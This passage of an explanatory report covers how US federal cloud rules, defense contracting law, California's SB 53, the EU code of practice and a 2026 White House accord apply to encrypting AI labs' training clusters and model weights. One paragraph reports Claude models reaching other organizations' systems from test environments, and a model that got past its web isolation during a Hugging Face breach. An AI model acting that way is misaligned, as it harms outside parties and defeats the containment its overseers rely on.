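These rules don't cover pretraining, even if the lab rents its cluster from an authorized cloud provider. Amazon's ordinary US regions, for example, are authorized at IL2, and a lab that trains there gets some of the same protections as government customers. But because the lab is not an agency and its data is not federal, FedRAMP does not require it to turn on any encryption that Amazon leaves to the customer.

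Suppose a lab has a shared cluster of 1,000 servers and moves them between training and answering requests as demand changes. If a request from a FedRAMP High customer could go to any of them, all 1,000 are likely to handle federal data and belong in the assessment. The provider would then have to protect the links between them and encrypt their storage under the High rules.

The lab could instead reserve 40 servers for government requests, with their own network and storage. The assessment would then cover those 40 and any shared system that could affect them, such as the software that assigns jobs to servers. The other 960 could stay outside the assessment if they could not reach the government's data. Encrypting and documenting a huge training cluster is expensive, so a lab has a strong reason to keep it separate from the government servers.

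IL5 seems to require separation. DISA defines a federal government community cloud, one of the two kinds of cloud eligible for IL5, as one whose resources "must be dedicated to federal government use". A server that trains a commercial model at night and serves defense users during the day would not meet that definition. The guide is inconsistent about physical separation, so a provider might argue that a software barrier is enough.

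It is unclear whether OpenAI runs its own FedRAMP Moderate service on separate servers from those it uses for training. Either way, validated modules are only recommended at that level.

### Fine-tuning on CUI in a government region

The rules apply to the systems used to fine-tune a model on CUI, but not to the lab's original cluster, which trained the model before any CUI was involved.

Who must meet the rules depends on who does the training. If a defense office orders a custom model through an authorized service, the provider's authorization covers the infrastructure, and the office is responsible for its data and keys. The office could also rent servers in a government region and fine-tune an open-weight model itself. FedRAMP would then cover the rented cloud but not the office's own system, because it does not apply to systems that a single agency runs for its own use. The office's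 authorizing official would have to approve that system under the Defense Department's own rules.

A lab could also do the work as a contractor. DISA says a contractor operating a system for the department at IL4 or IL5 acts on behalf of a mission owner and "must fulfill all Mission Owner requirements". The lab would therefore take on the mission owner's encryption duties, which include encrypting drives and storage with keys the department controls. This arrangement is primarily for fulfilling the contract. DISA distinguishes it from a contractor's "internal corporate cloud use cases", so the lab could not count on using the same space to train its next commercial model.

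Fine-tuning on sensitive documents creates other sensitive material. When the work is split across several servers, they exchange gradients, which are numbers that show how to adjust the weights after each batch of examples. Someone who captured the gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the training text. The servers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, in case the run fails. It would make little sense to encrypt the CUI but not the checkpoints.

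Moving the improved model back to the lab's own cluster after training can also cause problems. The new weights might contain memorized passages of CUI. DISA requires an authorizing official to approve any transfer of higher-level information to a lower-level cloud service, and a lab's ordinary cluster has no Impact Level. Weights tuned on government documents might also be "uniquely applied" to government data, in which case the contracting rule's exception for a company's algorithms would not cover them.

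### A contractor with CUI on its own systems

Labs can also receive CUI outside any cloud service. Suppose the Army hires a lab to build a maintenance assistant and sends the lab 2,000 repair manuals marked as CUI, which the lab's engineers store on a company file server. The lab is not providing a cloud service, so the Impact Levels do not apply to the server.

A separate contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defense contractors to protect such information on their own systems, generally by following NIST SP 800-171. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Defense Department began to phase into contracts in November 2025, either the company or an outside assessor checks compliance, depending on the contract.

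The encryption requirements resemble FedRAMP's. Under revision 2 of SP 800-171, the basis for the CMMC rules, a contractor must encrypt CUI in transit unless physical safeguards protect it, and must keep it confidential in storage. Any encryption used for this must be FIPS-validated. Revision 3 also calls for encryption in storage.

These requirements apply to the systems that hold CUI and to those that protect them. The training cluster is unaffected if the lab's engineers keep the manuals on the file server, but if they copy the manuals to the cluster to train the assistant, the parts of the cluster involved come under SP 800-171. The lab can limit how many machines are covered by setting aside a small, separate group for the contract.

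The lab could also put the manuals in a cloud. DISA "highly" recommends that contractors with CUI use a service authorized at IL4. It notes that the IL4 and IL5 baselines include every control that SP 800-171 refers to except two, CM-7(4) and IR-2(1). Neither concerns encryption, since CM-7(4) is about blocking unauthorized software and IR-2(1) is about simulated incidents in staff training.

A company's SP 800-171 attestation does not necessarily cover its training clusters. Anthropic's attestation, for example, is for Claude Enterprise, a product that contractors might use with their own CUI. Anthropic says the attestation is not a CMMC certification.

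### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already answered questions in classified settings, but training them on classified data would be new, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Such training could make surveillance reports or battlefield assessments part of the model.

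The reported plan would keep this work off the labs' usual clusters. Engadget reported in *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* that the training would use copies of the models in a secure data centre allowed to host classified projects. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances for access. The department planned to test the approach on unclassified data first.

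Such a cluster would face strict rules that depend on where it is and who runs it. If it were in a company's building, it would fall under the National Industrial Security Program, which governs how contractors protect classified information. If the company offered the cluster as a cloud service for data up to Secret, it would also need an IL6 authorization, and the Defense Department could try to break into the cluster at any time to test its security. If the cluster were on the department's premises, the department would assess it under its own process.

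This does not necessarily mean more encryption. Guarded rooms can replace some of it, so a classified cluster could leave links between its servers unencrypted where a careful commercial lab would encrypt them.

The lab's commercial weights would go into the facility, and the trained military version would have to stay there, because anyone with the model might be able to extract secrets from it. If the department changed suppliers, it would have to repeat the training on the new supplier's model. That is a real possibility. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90% of the classified work that used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers.

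It is unclear whether training on classified data had begun by December 2026. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which could mean anything from fine-tuning on official documents to a different set of instructions. GenAI.mil is also an unclassified system, so the phrase is not evidence of classified training.

### One model in two places

GPT-5.4 illustrates the limits of the rules. Amazon runs a copy in GovCloud at IL5, and OpenAI presumably still has the same weights on storage connected to its own research and training systems. FedRAMP and the Impact Levels treat the two copies very differently, even though the files could be identical.

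| | Copy in GovCloud | Copy on OpenAI's research storage |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Required for the government's data; Amazon may treat the weights as system data and encrypt them too | Not required |
| Location | Under US jurisdiction | Not restricted |
| Provider staff with access | Must be US persons | Not restricted |
| Security review | Outside assessor, FedRAMP and DISA | None |
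| Report to the government after a theft | Within an hour of deciding that the incident is reportable | Not required |

The right-hand column covers only FedRAMP and the Impact Levels. Other laws, contracts and the company's own policies may still apply.

The last row needs qualification. DISA counts unauthorized access to systems that store or process government data as a breach, so a theft of weights from GovCloud should count as one even if the thief took nothing else. Under FedRAMP's narrower 2026 rules, Davis Wright Tremaine explains, providers no longer have to report a merely "potential" loss of confidentiality. The new definition covers only incidents that affect federal customer data or are likely to. If someone stole only the weights from a civilian FedRAMP High service, the provider might not have to tell FedRAMP.

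Strong protection in GovCloud does little to prevent the theft of GPT-5.4 if OpenAI's research storage is weaker, because a thief can go after whichever copy is easier to steal. A defense analyst's questions are not on the research storage, so a spy who wants them has to attack GovCloud or the analyst's own systems.

The government has more reason to worry about sabotage. If someone altered the weights on OpenAI's storage before the company sent them to Amazon, the altered model could end up in the IL5 service. Encrypting the transfer would not prevent this, because the weights would already have been altered.

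## What governs encryption on the labs' own clusters?

The labs largely decide how to encrypt their own clusters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for encrypting model weights, but signing it is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights but lets them choose the method. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and seems to mainly concern how models behave. A US defense law from December 2025 could eventually impose security requirements on labs that supply the Defense Department, but it does not mention encryption.

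### What the labs have said

The labs' most specific public statements about encryption tend to concern customers' data. For example, OpenAI has long told business customers that it encrypts their data at rest with AES-256 and in transit with TLS. That statement does not cover the weights on OpenAI's research storage, the checkpoints saved during training or the links between accelerators.

In a 2024 post, OpenAI said that its research systems required more than one person to approve access to the storage holding research weights, and that network controls restricted what could leave. In another post that year, it proposed giving each GPU its own cryptographic identity and keeping weights encrypted until an authorized GPU loaded them, so a thief who copied the files could not use them elsewhere. OpenAI presented this as technology the industry still had to develop.

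When Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to a new model in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls. It highlighted two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Such a limit works because weights are large. If a model's weights take up 1,200 gigabytes and the cluster lets out at most 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 14 days of uninterrupted transfer, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. The limit also works against an intruder on a machine that has already decrypted the weights, which is probably one reason labs emphasize access and network limits.

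The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly states aims. It matches dangerous capabilities to security levels from the research organization RAND, which defines each level by the kind of attacker it should keep out. Two companies could therefore reach the same level with quite different encryption.

The labs revise these documents often, so their practices in December 2026 may be stricter than these older statements suggest. Outsiders also can't easily check those practices. The labs obtain commercial audit reports such as SOC 2 for their business products, but each lab chooses which systems its report covers. A customer has to read the report's system description to find out whether it includes a training cluster.

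### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns some of these voluntary statements into legal commitments. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

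The law does not mention encryption, so one company could write that it encrypts every checkpoint while another describes only its access controls. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets or their own security.

However, a company has to follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A promise to encrypt weights therefore has more legal force in this framework than in a blog post, but the rule also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

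### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce it from August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

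The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act's requirement still applies to Meta if it offers such a model in the EU.

The code is the only one of these measures to go into detail on encryption. For unreleased weights, it calls on signatories to:

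- encrypt the weights in storage and transport with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents
- use confidential computing, where appropriate, to protect them while in use

Signatories to the code may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code does not require FIPS 140 validation. It requires longer keys than FedRAMP High, which accepts AES with 128-bit keys. It also covers data in use, for which FedRAMP High has no encryption control.

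The rule on storage should cover checkpoints too. The meaning of "transport" is less clear inside a training cluster, where accelerators exchange gradients and, in some common set-ups, pieces of the weights. Read literally, the rule would require a lab to encrypt those pieces but not the gradients sent over the same cable. A lab could reasonably argue that "transport" means only moving a stored copy from one system to another.

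### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The two-page text sets out four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
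2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The controls cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and models that hack into other systems. Neither Mascellino's list of the controls nor the summary by Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, includes encryption or protection against the theft of weights.

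That emphasis fits the incidents that preceded the Accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems from test environments. OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Encrypting the weights on disk would not have stopped these models, because they were already running.

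The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim for the board committee to meet by then.

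A company could include encryption of weights in its minimum standards, but these published commitments don't require it. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing the Accord. The phrase "morally binding" in the title is President Trump's.

The audits may differ a great deal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One lab's auditor could test how the lab stores its weights while another's looks only at safeguards against biological misuse, and both labs would have kept their commitment. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of audit, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Still, the gap she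 identifies is real. FedRAMP, by comparison, requires its assessors to be accredited and to work from a common list of controls.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Anthropic and OpenAI have trained models in their data centres. An auditor hired by a lab may therefore need the cloud company's cooperation to learn how a rented cluster's underlying network is protected.

### A defense law that covers weights

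Congress came closer to regulating the labs' development systems in the annual defense policy law for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then to make contractors follow the framework by amending its contracting rules or taking similar action.

The law covers an acquired AI system and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". It lists model weights, source code, training data, the methods used to develop the system and the software used to evaluate it. A lab's research systems hold all of these. The framework must also deal with theft, tampering and the poisoning of training data.

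It is harder to say whether the law covers a particular cluster. The law binds companies that have a contract "or other agreement" with the department under which they develop, deploy, store or host a covered system. Amazon, for example, hosts GPT-5.4 in GovCloud and should be covered if it does so under a defense contract. OpenAI trained the model for the general market and could argue that it did not do so "under" any agreement with the department.

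The department could reply that OpenAI has its own agreement to supply classified networks and that the law expressly includes the components used in development. This argument seems closer to the law's purpose, since the law would otherwise mostly not cover the original weights and training data of commercial models. But the law has no language on subcontractors, and much will depend on how the department writes the rule.

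The law's security requirements may not apply to Anthropic for now, though they apply to its competitors, because the department considers it a security risk and has excluded it from defense contracts. After an appeals court upheld one of the exclusions, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

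Section 1513 does not mention encryption; Congress left the choice of measures for AI suppliers to the department. Another provision of the same act covers encryption for staff in sensitive national security roles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

An encryption requirement could still come from the standards the department must build on. As far as feasible, the framework has to draw on NIST's SP 800 publications and extend existing schemes such as CMMC, the certification programme for contractors that handle CUI. If the department applied CMMC's rule on FIPS-validated encryption to model weights, a lab would need validated modules on the storage that holds them, even if that storage held no government data.

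For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which could bring them close to the IL5 rules. However, the department must also weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's task. A lab would have a good argument against encrypting every link in a training cluster if it noticeably slowed training.

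### Progress since the law passed

The law set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 (Ferraro, 2026, *CMMC For AI?*). It is unclear what the department reported. Ferraro notes that CMMC itself began with a provision in the defense law for fiscal 2020 and became final only in the autumn of 2025.

CMMC is also unsettled. The department suspended its second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026, while a task force reviews the programme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). That phase would have required outside assessments for many more contracts. The first phase, in which companies largely assess themselves, continues. In September the department was still reviewing industry's comments on the reform, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon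 pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. New rules for AI suppliers that build on CMMC will probably have to wait until the department decides how to reform it.

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 does not appear to change section 1513. The summary of the subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* mentions no amendment to it. The bill's own section 1513 is a different provision, on policy for autonomous weapons and other AI that influences the use of force. Other sections would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for getting new models onto the department's platforms faster.

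That text dates from May 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress could still add or remove AI provisions before agreeing on a final text.

A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The department could learn more from the reports about how labs protect their systems, but the guidance could only recommend encryption, not require it.

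### The rules side by side

The table compares these measures with FedRAMP High, using its 2023 baseline, and with IL5.

| Measure | Validated modules | In transit | At rest | Key control | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Required | Encryption or physical protection | Encryption of government and system data | Provider may hold the keys | Accredited assessor, then FedRAMP |
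| IL5 | Required | As FedRAMP High, plus encryption from the user to the service's network | Encryption of defense data | Defense Department, with exceptions | Accredited assessor, then DISA |
| EU code | Not required | Encryption of unreleased weights | Encryption of unreleased weights | Keys in a security chip | European Commission supervises |
| SB 53 | Not specified | Company describes its own practices | Company describes its own practices | Not specified | No compulsory audit; attorney general enforces |
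| White House Accord | No published requirement | No published requirement | No published requirement | No published requirement | Auditor hired by the company |
| Section 1513 | Left to the Defense Department | Left to the Defense Department | Left to the Defense Department | Left to the Defense Department | Left to the Defense Department |

The requirements in the first two rows protect the government's information, while the EU code and SB 53 concern the company's own weights. A lab could therefore satisfy the EU code and still fall short of FedRAMP High, for example by encrypting its weights with an unvalidated module. It could also meet FedRAMP High without satisfying the EU code, because FedRAMP High does not clearly cover a commercial model's weights.

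Key control is the hardest requirement to apply to a lab's own cluster. At IL5, it is meant to keep the keys away from the company that runs the hardware. A lab that owns its cluster both owns the data and runs the hardware, so no outside customer can hold the keys. The lab can only divide control internally, for instance by ensuring that the engineers who run the storage cannot decrypt weights without a second team. A lab that rents its cluster, much like a defense office in GovCloud, can hold the keys to its stored weights itself or leave them with the cloud provider.
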